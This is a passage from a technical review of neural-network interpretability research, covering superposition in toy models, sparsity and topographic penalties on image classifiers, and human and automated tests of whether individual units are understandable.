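$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

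With five features and two hidden units, the network stores more features when they are rarer. If the features are always present, it stores only the two most important. If each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

A single hidden unit can represent two features as opposites by computing $h = x_1 - x_2$. The outputs are $\operatorname{ReLU}(h)$ and $\operatorname{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the outputs are correctly 1 and 0. If both features are 1, $h$ is 0 and both are lost. When the features are independent and each is present 10% of the time, both are present in only 1% of cases, so sharing the unit causes little error.

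Another experiment in the same paper trained a ReLU network with 40 hidden units to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When features were present at least 30% of the time, each unit represented one feature. At 10%, a few units mixed features slightly, and at 0.1% all of them mixed features heavily. A network is therefore most likely to combine rare features. A unit that combines five features, each present 0.1% of the time, is active on only about 0.5% of inputs, so it looks very sparse.

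*Toy Models of Superposition* found that adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from its models but increased the loss. It interprets this as the penalty eliminating features below some threshold of importance. The remaining units are easier to understand partly because the network represents fewer features.

Many of the mixed units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. They resemble the ResNet-50 unit that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs. An L1 penalty removes weak responses first, so it should help more with these units than with units that respond equally to two things.

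#### Networks with spare units

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, gave their networks more units than features. Their main task has 512 features, which a random projection compresses into 64 inputs. A layer of 1,024 ReLU units then has to help recover the original features. Each feature is present in one sample in 64, so a sample contains eight on average. They measured how monosemantic unit $i$ is by presenting one feature at a time:

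$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j h_i(F_j)}$$

where $h_i(F_j)$ is the unit's activation when only feature $j$ is present, at full strength. A unit that responds equally to cats and cars scores 0.5, however rare they are, so this measure catches what a sparsity score misses. Jermyn and colleagues counted units above 0.999 as monosemantic.

Networks with the same loss differed greatly in how many monosemantic units they had. Higher learning rates produced more of these units. In the network with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, five had two, and the other four had units that were nearly monosemantic.

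The monosemantic units had negative biases, so each responded only if its input was strong enough. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1. This silenced every unit, so they used weight decay to raise the biases slowly until the units began to respond, then turned weight decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried. Each network still had 65 mixed units, which together made a small correction to all the outputs.

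They compared this with an L1 penalty on the activations. The best L1 network was about as monosemantic, with a slightly higher loss. A penalty that was too strong harmed performance on the task, and one that was too weak left more mixed units. The two methods probably have similar effects because L1 also lowers the biases. Raising a bias slightly raises every active response by the same amount, so the L1 gradient pushes the bias down each time the unit responds.

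These results are more encouraging than those of *Toy Models of Superposition*, mainly because the networks had spare units. With 256 to 512 units for the 512 features, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss than the others, and with more than 512 units they had lower loss. Even with spare units, almost no monosemantic units formed when a sample contained about 128 features, twice the number of inputs. On a harder task involving absolute values, starting with negative biases did not work reliably unless the learning rate was high or the weight decay slow. The number of features is unknown for a real convolutional network, so it is hard to say which of these cases such a network resembles.

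### Activation penalties in image classifiers

Choi and colleagues tested an L1 penalty on real images. Their network for handwritten digits is not convolutional, but they measured its activations in unusual detail. The penalty applied to one layer of 100 units:

| | Standard network | With L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.85% | 2.35% |
| Average positive activation | 4.93 | 1.29 |
| Share of zeros | 34% | 97% |
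| Dead units | 13% | 39% |

Activations shrank to about a quarter of their former size, which could be partly due to rescaling. But rescaling can't produce zeros, so the layer did become sparser. About 97% of responses were zero, and dead units account for 39 of those percentage points. The other 61 units were zero on about 95% of images, so an image activated three units on average.

Units in the network with the L1 penalty typically responded to one or two of the ten digits, while units in the standard network responded to several. This is some evidence that sparsity narrows what a unit responds to. But a unit that responds to two digits is still mixed, and the L1 penalty does not favour pairs that look alike.

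The dead units did no visible harm in this layer, which had far more units than necessary. When the layer had only eight units, the penalty raised the error rate from 10.5% to 88.65%. A network that outputs "1" for every test image has the same error rate, so the layer evidently passed on no information. Dead units can also make a layer appear sparser than its working units are, so reporting the share of zeros among live units separately is useful. Leaky ReLU, which Leavitt and Morcos used to eliminate dead units, is not a good remedy here because it replaces the zeros with small negative numbers.

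Choi and colleagues also trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and penalized the fully connected layer above them. The error rate fell from 26.6% to 20.6%. It also fell in six other settings with less data, different layer widths or different training algorithms, though in two of them by less than a percentage point. But on the digits, the L1 penalty slightly increased the error when there was less training data. They conclude that sparsity has no consistent relationship with accuracy. They also built datasets with a known number of independent factors. Even with only ten factors, where a sparse representation might seem most suitable, a stronger L1 penalty did not improve accuracy and often reduced it.

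*Top-GAP* (2024) includes a more direct test, which applies L1 penalties to the convolutional activations of a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of 200 bird species. It measures how much the centre and the corners of the image influence the network, and considers the network more interpretable when the centre has a strong influence and the corners have a weak one.

| Penalized activations | λ | Accuracy | Centre | Corner |
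|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.1 | 69% | 0.536 | 0.113 |
| Last layer | 1 | 63% | 0.514 | 0.002 |
| All layers | 0.00001 | 69% | 0.488 | 0.416 |
| All layers | 0.001 | 19% | 0.335 | 0.260 |

The stronger penalty almost eliminated the influence of the corners when applied to the last layer, but it lowered accuracy by six points. Applying it to all layers ruined the network, probably because early layers have to respond to edges and textures almost everywhere. *Top-GAP* proposes a method that combines L1 with other components, and this method achieved the same focus on the centre without the loss of accuracy.

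Less influence from the corners suggests that the network relies less on the background. It does not show that any filter has a single meaning, since a filter could ignore the background and still respond to beaks in some photographs and feet in others. These experiments show that L1 makes responses sparser and that too much of it destroys accuracy, but they provide little evidence about what convolutional filters mean.

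### Topographic training

Two results from 2026 also raise doubts about how closely sparsity and meaning are connected, although neither comes from a convolutional network. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, on 100 classes from ImageNet. They arranged the units of certain layers on a grid and penalized differences between the weights of neighbours:

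$$L_{\text{topo}} = \alpha \sum_{(i,j)\in E} \lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2$$

where $E$ contains all pairs of neighbours. The penalty acts on weights, not activations, and is meant to place units with similar functions next to each other, as in parts of the brain.

The measure of monosemanticity is based on the entropy $H$ of a unit's activation across classes:

$$M = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

A unit scores 1 if it responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all 100. The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it, which is not a significant difference. A unit that responded equally to 34 classes would score about the same. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6% with the penalty.

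The penalty made the units most responsive to a class more influential as a group, but no more selective individually. Ranka and colleagues took the 16 units that responded most to a class and copied their activations from an image of that class into an image of another. In the penalized network, this changed the output 2.79 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random units, compared with 1.68 times in the standard network.

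Ranka and colleagues also report that a sparse autoencoder needed 11% fewer active features to describe the network with the penalty. This finding is less certain, because the lower accuracy may explain part of it and the reported averages of over 1,100 active features do not fit the autoencoder they describe, which should allow only 32. They acknowledge that the monosemanticity result is also limited, since a unit for wheels would score poorly because many classes have wheels.

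### Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward

In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report obtaining monosemantic units without a sparsity penalty. They trained a separate three-layer module on the image embeddings of CLIP-ViT-L/14, a pretrained vision transformer, rather than retraining an image classifier.

Forward-forward training gives each layer its own loss instead of passing gradients back through the whole network. The module's units are divided into groups, one for each broad category, such as dogs (about 300 categories for ImageNet). Each group receives the sum of two embeddings, either both from its own category or one from another category. Each layer learns to make its mean squared activation high for matching pairs and low for the others.

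This loss does not favour sparse responses. The activations (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) have the same average square, 4, so the loss is the same for both. But the groups impose strong sparsity. During training, only the group for an image's category processes that image. With 300 categories, that is one unit in 300. Tang and colleagues have therefore replaced the sparsity penalty with a structure that depends on labels, similar to that of class-specific filters.

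To evaluate the units, they collected the 20 images that activated each one most. A language model described the images and proposed a concept they shared, and two language models then judged whether each description contained it. One judged the concept present in about 83% of cases and the other in about 82%. Some first-layer units responded to specific objects, such as eggnog. One second-layer unit responded to chains, knots, padlocks and necklaces, and one third-layer unit responded to water in the background.

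The scores cover 430 units that Tang and colleagues selected because their top images were similar to each other, so they do not represent the average unit. The test also uses the same 20 images to propose the concept and to check it. It leaves out weaker activations, where a second meaning would be most likely to appear. It also leaves out images that do not activate the unit, so a label that is too general would pass. The main results include no comparison with CLIP's own units, a sparse autoencoder or a module without the groups, so we cannot tell how much the training method contributed.

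Tang and colleagues also used the algorithm to train classifiers from scratch. These reached 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.9% and 65.9% for ordinary training. The monosemanticity scores apply only to the modules trained on CLIP embeddings, not to these classifiers.

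## Tests with people

A person who understands a unit should be able to predict how it responds to new images. In a stricter test, the person would predict where in the image the unit responds, or how the network's output would change if the unit were removed. Agreement that a phrase fits a few images is much weaker evidence of understanding.

The choice of question can greatly change the result. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), people judged whether images generated to excite single units of AlexNet looked like familiar objects. They consistently recognised an object for fewer than 5% of the units in the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layer above it. Bau and colleagues' raters confirmed descriptions for about three quarters of the filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but they saw patches of real photographs and only had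 to accept or reject a phrase.

### Choosing between two images

The main experimental design comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). Participants see up to nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then pick which of two new images activates the unit more.

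In the first experiment, ten participants judged units of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They were right in 92% of trials with photographs as references and in 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they scored close to 50%, about what guessing would give. In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people.

If a participant recognises the right image in a share $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is $k + (1-k)/2$, so a score of 80% corresponds to recognition in 60% of trials. People with a perfect score can always tell the unit's strongest images from its weakest, but they may not know what the unit detects. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that detects feathers. Its strongest images would probably all show birds,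 so a participant could choose correctly while believing that the unit detects beaks.

Polysemantic units can also score well. If a filter responds equally to cats and cars, nine reference images will almost certainly include both, and the participant only has to notice that the new image resembles some of them. The task doesn't involve the network's output, so it cannot show whether the unit affects any decision.

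Participants can sometimes find the answer by elimination. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that people could solve by noticing that the unit does not respond to monkeys. To measure how much this matters, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

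The 2023 study reported scores of 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. With the new baselines, the ResNet-50 is 23 points above chance and the transformer about 26. Because this reverses their order, small differences between networks on this task mean little.

### Larger and newer networks

Zimmermann and colleagues used the task to find out whether progress in computer vision had made units easier to understand. They recruited over 1,900 people online and tested 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 participants per unit. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

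With photographs as references, every network scored around 80%. None did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest architectures did slightly worse. Larger networks and more training data did not improve the scores.

These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one new image is among those that activate the unit most and the other is among those that activate it least. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and units that were originally easy did not reliably stay easy. People had learned to recognise a unit's extreme responses but could not predict its more moderate ones well.

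None of the nine networks was trained with an activation penalty, but Zimmermann and colleagues also analysed two properties that such penalties encourage. The first was the sparsity of each unit's responses, measured as the share of zeros in its feature maps and as the share of images on which the whole map was zero. Neither measure was strongly related to how well people did. The second was local contrast, which is high when a response is concentrated in one place. It was not strongly related either, and its correlation with the human scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across the networks.

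This suggests that sparse or compact responses are not enough to make a unit recognisable, but the evidence is not conclusive. A penalty can make units much sparser than those in ordinary networks. The human scores are also noisy, since a score of 80% from 30 responses has a standard error of 7 points.

### A score without participants

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet this way would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each new image $q$, they calculate its average similarity to the strong references minus its average similarity to the weak ones, $\Delta(q)$. The estimated chance of a correct choice is

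$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $q^+$ is the strongly activating image, $q^-$ the weakly activating one, and $\sigma$ the function that compresses any number to between 0 and 1. The average of $p$ over 20 trials is the unit's machine interpretability score.

The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16, and the calculation presumably divides by this value rather than multiplying by it. The similarities are cosines, which cannot exceed 1, so multiplying would limit $p$ to about 0.65, but the published scores reach 0.99. Dividing gives a $p$ of 0.92 if $\Delta$ is 0.3 for the strong image and −0.1 for the weak one.

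The machine scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80 for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the machine scores to predict new results. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the highest-scoring units, worst on the lowest-scoring units, and in between on randomly chosen ones.

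The machine score also has the task's weaknesses. It mainly measures whether the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike, which can happen when the unit has learned nothing. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colours.

Because they didn't have to pay participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers scored higher, as one would expect if a shortage of units causes mixing.

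Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training. The score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined while accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

Nearly all of the 835 networks come from timm, a library of pretrained image models. The study does not compare penalized networks with standard ones, but it suggests developing a version of the score with a usable gradient so that researchers could train networks to improve it directly.

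### Combinations of filters

People may find certain combinations of filters easier to recognise than single filters. In their 2024 study, Colin and colleagues tested 80 filters from each of two standard networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They compared each filter with a combination taken from the same layer. To find the combinations, they approximated the layer's activations $A$, with one row per image and one column per filter, as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

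$$A \approx Z D^{\top}$$

Each column of $D$ is a combination of filters, and $Z$ gives the strength of each combination in each image. For every filter, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, calculated ten combinations, and tested the one that was strongest in the most images.

The study recruited 481 people, and 392 completed it successfully. In the second and third experiments, the weak references came from the same or related categories as the strong ones, which made elimination harder.

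| Experiment | Single filters | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Combinations scored 4 to 9 points higher, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. This method leaves the trained network unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. A test of a penalty would therefore have to compare it with combinations as well as with single filters from a standard network. The evidence for combinations is mixed, though. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues applied their machine score to two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic improvement over the original units.

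### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the choice between two images with tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. Participants see a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and heatmaps of where the feature responds. In one task, they click where they expect the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

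The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. If the clicked pixel has a higher value than a share $p$ of all pixels, and the average value exceeds a share $p_\mu$, a click above the average scores

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu}$$

and one below it scores $0.5\,p/p_\mu$. Suppose the average lies at the 70th percentile. A click at the 91st percentile then scores 0.85, and one at the 35th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but uniformly random clicks would average only 0.40 in this example. The formula is thus somewhat harsh on features that respond in a small area.

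CLIP measures the plausibility of each person's description of a feature, meaning how well the text fits the image regions where the feature responds most. A language model measures agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions are.

The study analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six vision transformers. Two had ordinary supervised training, and the other four were foundation models, which are pretrained for use in many tasks.

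| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, although its features came last in pointing and agreement. A researcher's impression that a set of pictures makes sense is therefore less reliable than a test.

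The features came from sparse autoencoders that Colin and colleagues fitted to the six finished networks, none of which had a sparsity penalty on its activations. Their strongest finding, which still matters for penalties, was that models whose features responded in smaller areas scored higher, with correlations of 0.91 for pointing, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. They measured concentration by the L1/L2 ratio of the heatmap, rescaled so that 0 means an even response and 1 means a single active pixel.

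This appears to conflict with the 2023 study, in which contrast and sparseness did not predict human scores. But that study compared single units within a network, whereas this one compares the averages of only six models, which may differ in many other ways. Colin and colleagues cite DINOv3 as encouraging because its training explicitly promotes local features. It did much better than DINOv2 at pointing, but so did CLIP, and they mention no such objective for CLIP. Showing that the objective was responsible would require adding it to an otherwise identical network.

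### Networks trained with a penalty

Hardly anyone has tested penalized convolutional networks on people, and no forced-choice experiment appears to have compared one with its standard counterpart. The closest is a 2021 user study by Wickramanayake and colleagues, in which twenty volunteers ranked the comprehensibility of features from several networks, including the interpretable CNN and their own network. The average ranks show which network's features people prefer, but a network could come first even if the volunteers understood none of the features well. The study also compares whole methods, so it cannot separate the effect of the filter loss from that of the mask.

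*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) reports more encouraging results for a different kind of network, autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then rebuild it. Participants adjusted these numbers to make the output match a target image. Some models had a penalty on total correlation, which discourages statistical dependence between the numbers. When participants thought aloud while working with handwritten digits, they gave more labels, such as "thickness", to the numbers in these models than to those in ordinary autoencoders. Different participants' labels were also more consistent.

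This suggests that a penalty on internal responses can help people, at least with ten numbers and simple images. The task lets people change a number and watch the result, which they cannot do with a filter in a classifier. The penalty left some numbers with little effect on the output, so part of the benefit may come from having fewer numbers to understand.

Two other papers test sparsity but not penalties on filters. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), online workers tried to predict a model's behaviour after seeing the features that its final layer uses. This tests the link between features and the network's decision, which the forced-choice task omits, but the sparsity is in the final layer's weights. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) includes three studies, each with 21 to 23 participants, on a model that connects images and text. In one, participants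 rated how well descriptions fitted an image. The descriptions came from a dense model, a sparse model, and a model designed to be both sparse and disentangled, so the comparison can separate the effect of disentanglement from that of sparsity. However, a description can fit the image without showing what any unit does.

For most penalties, the only evidence from people is the authors' own inspection of pictures. This is true of the compositional CNN, PICNN, and the original papers on the interpretable CNN, where the authors named the filters themselves. It is also true of *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021), which penalizes filters in the same group for responding in different areas of an image. Its evidence consists of pictures of what selected filters respond to and counts of unique detectors, obtained with the kind of label-based measure described earlier.

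### What a fair trial would need

A fair trial would compare networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy. Matching accuracy matters because less accurate networks tend to have higher machine scores. The ResNet-50 in the 2024 study scored higher after one epoch than any of the 835 finished networks did on average. A penalty that only held back learning could therefore appear to make a network more interpretable. To check for this, researchers could include a standard network and stop its training when it reached the penalized network's accuracy. If the method also changes the architecture, they would need a network with that change but no penalty.

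Researchers should choose the units at random and report separately how many are dead. A dead unit has no strongly activating images to show, so leaving such units out of the results would hide one of the main drawbacks of a sparsity penalty. The new images should include weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones. *Beyond the Hard Budget* illustrates units in a similar way, with the ten strongest, ten middle and ten weakest images that activate each one. It also starts the penalized and unpenalized autoencoders from the same random weights to show how the penalty changes a particular unit.

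The task has to suit the property that the penalty promotes. The forced-choice task would give class-specific filters an unfair advantage. If a filter responds only to cats, people can pick the cat in every trial without knowing whether the filter detects heads or legs. Choosing strong and weak reference images from the same category would not fully solve this problem, because a perfectly class-specific filter might respond to every cat, leaving no cats for the weak references. Asking people to point to where the filter responds would distinguish heads from legs. For the interpretable CNN, the heatmaps should come from before the mask layer.

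Finally, participants should not know which network a unit comes from. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows how to do this, although it concerns language models. Twelve raters examined 342 randomly chosen features from two types of autoencoder without knowing which type each feature came from. They wrote an explanation where they could and marked each feature as interpretable, uninterpretable or uncertain.

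Such a trial would be inexpensive. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated in 2023 that detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 84 units per network and 30 responses per unit. At 40 trials per person, that is 63 people per network. Testing four networks at three levels of difficulty would take 756 people, and paying them the study's rate of $2.79 each would cost about $2,100. Fees and discarded responses would roughly double the cost. Detecting a difference of five points would take about four times as many units.

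## Does a low penalty make a network understandable?

With so few tests on people, the case for the penalties rests mostly on an indirect argument. To get from a low penalty to an understandable network, it needs four premises:

1. The penalty captures what people mean by a meaningful unit.
2. The units keep the property on new images.
3. People can name a unit that has the property.
4. The network's decisions depend on the unit in the way its name suggests.

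Each of the four premises can fail while the others hold. If each held for 80% of a network's filters, and the failures were independent, all four would hold for 41%.

### What the penalty assumes

Many of the penalties use no labels for parts or concepts. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a limit on what a method can learn from images alone. In their sense, a representation is disentangled if changing one factor in the image, such as an object's size, changes only one number in the representation. Their theorem concerns two or more statistically independent factors, $z$. It states that there are infinitely many reversible ways to convert these into new factors, $f(z)$, such that

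$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ for all } i, j$$

for all $u$ in the first case and almost all $u$ in the second. The equation on the left means that the new factors have the same distribution as the old ones. The condition on the right means that every new factor depends on every old one.

For example, suppose a set of images differs only in the size and brightness of an object, both expressed as percentiles. One possible conversion turns the percentiles into positions on a bell curve, rotates these by 45 degrees, and turns the results back into percentiles:

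| Size | Brightness | New factor 1 | New factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 50 | 76 | 24 |
| 84 | 84 | 92 | 50 |

Raising only the brightness changes both new factors. But across all the images, the new factors are as evenly spread and as independent as size and brightness, and they describe the images equally well. A method given only the images therefore cannot determine which pair is the natural one. The earlier rotation example showed this for uncorrelated filters, and the theorem extends it to fully independent factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data would not help.

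The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice. It means that something other than the images has to favour the natural factors, either labels or built-in assumptions that happen to fit the data. A penalized classifier has some of both. The task loss uses class labels, and ReLU acts on each filter separately, which gives single filters a special status that mixtures lack. Each penalty then adds an assumption of its own:

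| Penalty | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filter loss | A part appears once, in one compact place | Fur, stripes, two cats |
| Decorrelation | Different things vary independently | Heads and legs, which usually appear together |
| Feature diversity loss | Different things are in different places | The colour and shape of a bill |
| Class-specific gate, PICNN | Meanings follow class boundaries | Wheels, which cars and trucks share |
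| L1 | Each image contains few meaningful things | Cluttered scenes |

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 autoencoders with six methods, most of which penalize dependence between the numbers that represent an image. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers then looked for a measure that could identify the well-disentangled networks without labels. None of the measures they tried was clearly related to the disentanglement scores, including the estimated dependence between the numbers, which some of the methods penalize directly. A low penalty therefore did not identify the good networks. Image classifiers may do better because they have class labels, but these results are a good reason to train each penalized network with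 several seeds.

### New images

The property that a penalty encourages can carry over well to new images of the same kind as the training images. Leavitt and Morcos applied their selectivity penalty to small batches of training images, and the units' selectivity on the test set changed as intended.

A unit may not keep its meaning on a different kind of data. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single units of the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). For one unit, the sentences that activated it most suggested a different meaning in each of three datasets. Many other units behaved similarly. A filter trained on cropped photographs of animals could have the same problem if it responds to any round shape on top of a larger one. It would look like a head detector because only heads fit that description in those photographs, but it might respond to lamps in street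 scenes. Oikarinen and colleagues cite the BERT result as a reason to confirm a unit's label on several datasets.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) warns that when two factors are correlated in the training data, a model may merge them into one, such as overall size. Penalizing dependence can encourage this, as the decorrelation penalty does with filters for a cat's head and legs.

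*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) reports that when factors are correlated, no representation can encode them in independent parts, even if every factor is labeled, and that minimizing the mutual information between the parts lowers performance. Minimizing conditional mutual information, the dependence that remains once a factor is known, worked better and still worked when the correlations changed. But this method needs labels for the factors, which most activation penalties are meant to avoid.

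Researchers have tested some penalized classifiers on altered images, including Q-SENN on images with artificial backgrounds and the low-selectivity networks on damaged photographs. Those tests measured accuracy, which can stay high even when a filter's meaning changes. A direct test of whether the meaning changes would label each filter using one collection of images and check whether the label still fits on another. Nobody appears to have done this for a penalized convolutional network.

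### From a property to a name

A filter can have a low penalty and still have no simple name. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) found that combinations of concepts describe units more accurately than single concepts do. A description like "cat or dog, but not indoors" might be correct, but a person would struggle to follow a prediction that depends on fifty such filters.

Researchers usually judge whether filters are nameable with a measure that stands in for human judgement. Such a measure may be reliable for ordinary networks but not for networks trained to optimise it. Leavitt and Morcos saw signs of this when they rewarded a high selectivity index and checked the units with a second measure, precision. For CIFAR-10, precision is the share of a unit's 1,000 most activating test images that belong to the most common class among them. The unit in the earlier example, which responds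 to only ten cat images, has a perfect index. But the other 990 images in its top 1,000 produce no response, and only about a tenth of them are cats, so its precision is about 0.11. In ResNet20, the index and precision rose together when the penalty was weak, but the relationship was less consistent when the penalty was strong. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that rarely active units, like the cat unit, explain the difference.

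A measure can also give good scores to a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that the input may already consist of sparse features, and that multiplying it by random weights preserves this structure. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a similar problem with saliency maps, heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly influenced a decision. When other researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones, many methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps looked sensible because they highlighted edges, which people notice anyway. Tests of a penalty should therefore include an untrained network, to show how much of the score comes from the images and the architecture.

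### Where the information goes

Zhang and colleagues claim that people can directly identify the object parts that an interpretable CNN uses for its decisions. This is true only if the network carries little other information in places the penalty doesn't constrain, such as weak activations or other layers.

Experiments with language models show how weak activations can carry it. Elhage and colleagues (2022), on the Transformer Circuits Thread, introduced the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, an activation function that makes the units in a layer compete:

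$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Strong responses survive and weaker ones shrink. Units became much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard spread, restored the performance. A small example suggests why:

| Responses of four units | After SoLU | After normalisation |
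|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the signal shared by two units is a tenth as strong as the signal in a single unit, and a person inspecting the layer would probably ignore it. After normalisation, it is more than half as strong, so later layers can still use it.

In a blind test, Elhage and colleagues judged whether each unit had a plausible interpretation from the text that activated it most. SoLU raised the share of units that did from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, and from 33% to 42% in a model with 64. One of the researchers then sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations, although this check was not blind. In a later note, the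 researchers wrote that they had become more pessimistic about judging units by their strongest examples, at least when a method optimises for clean strong activations.

*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) applies SoLU to convolutional networks. Even without SoLU, batch normalisation in the next layer could magnify weak responses in a similar way.

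Most of the penalties also act on only one high layer, so the filters below it can stay as mixed as before, and fully connected layers above it can recombine what the penalty separated. In a ResNet, skip connections can carry information around the penalized filters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes from SoLU that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition. It suggests constraining the whole network instead, such as by training with sparse weights.

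Locatello and colleagues found that a penalty can fail to reduce dependence between the numbers researchers use. Their autoencoders represent each factor by a mean plus random noise. Most of the methods penalize dependence between the noisy values, but researchers use the means afterwards. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy values less dependent and the means more dependent, except in a method that penalizes the means. This can happen when the noise hides the dependence between the means. If two means are always equal, with a variance of 0.01, and the noise has a variance of 1, the noisy values have a correlation of only 0.01.

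### What removing a unit shows

Researchers can test whether a decision depends on a unit by setting the unit's output to zero. A large effect shows that the trained network uses the unit, but a small effect may only mean that other units provide the same information. Suppose a network scores a photograph 4 points higher for "cat" than for any other class, and two filters that respond to heads each add 3 points to the cat score. Removing either filter leaves the cat score 1 point ahead, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both puts the cat score 2 points behind, which changes the decision.

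Leavitt and Morcos cite a language model with a unit that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. Removing it barely affected the model's ability to detect sentiment. They also point out that removing a unit cannot show whether a network needs to learn such units, because the rest of the network developed with the unit present.

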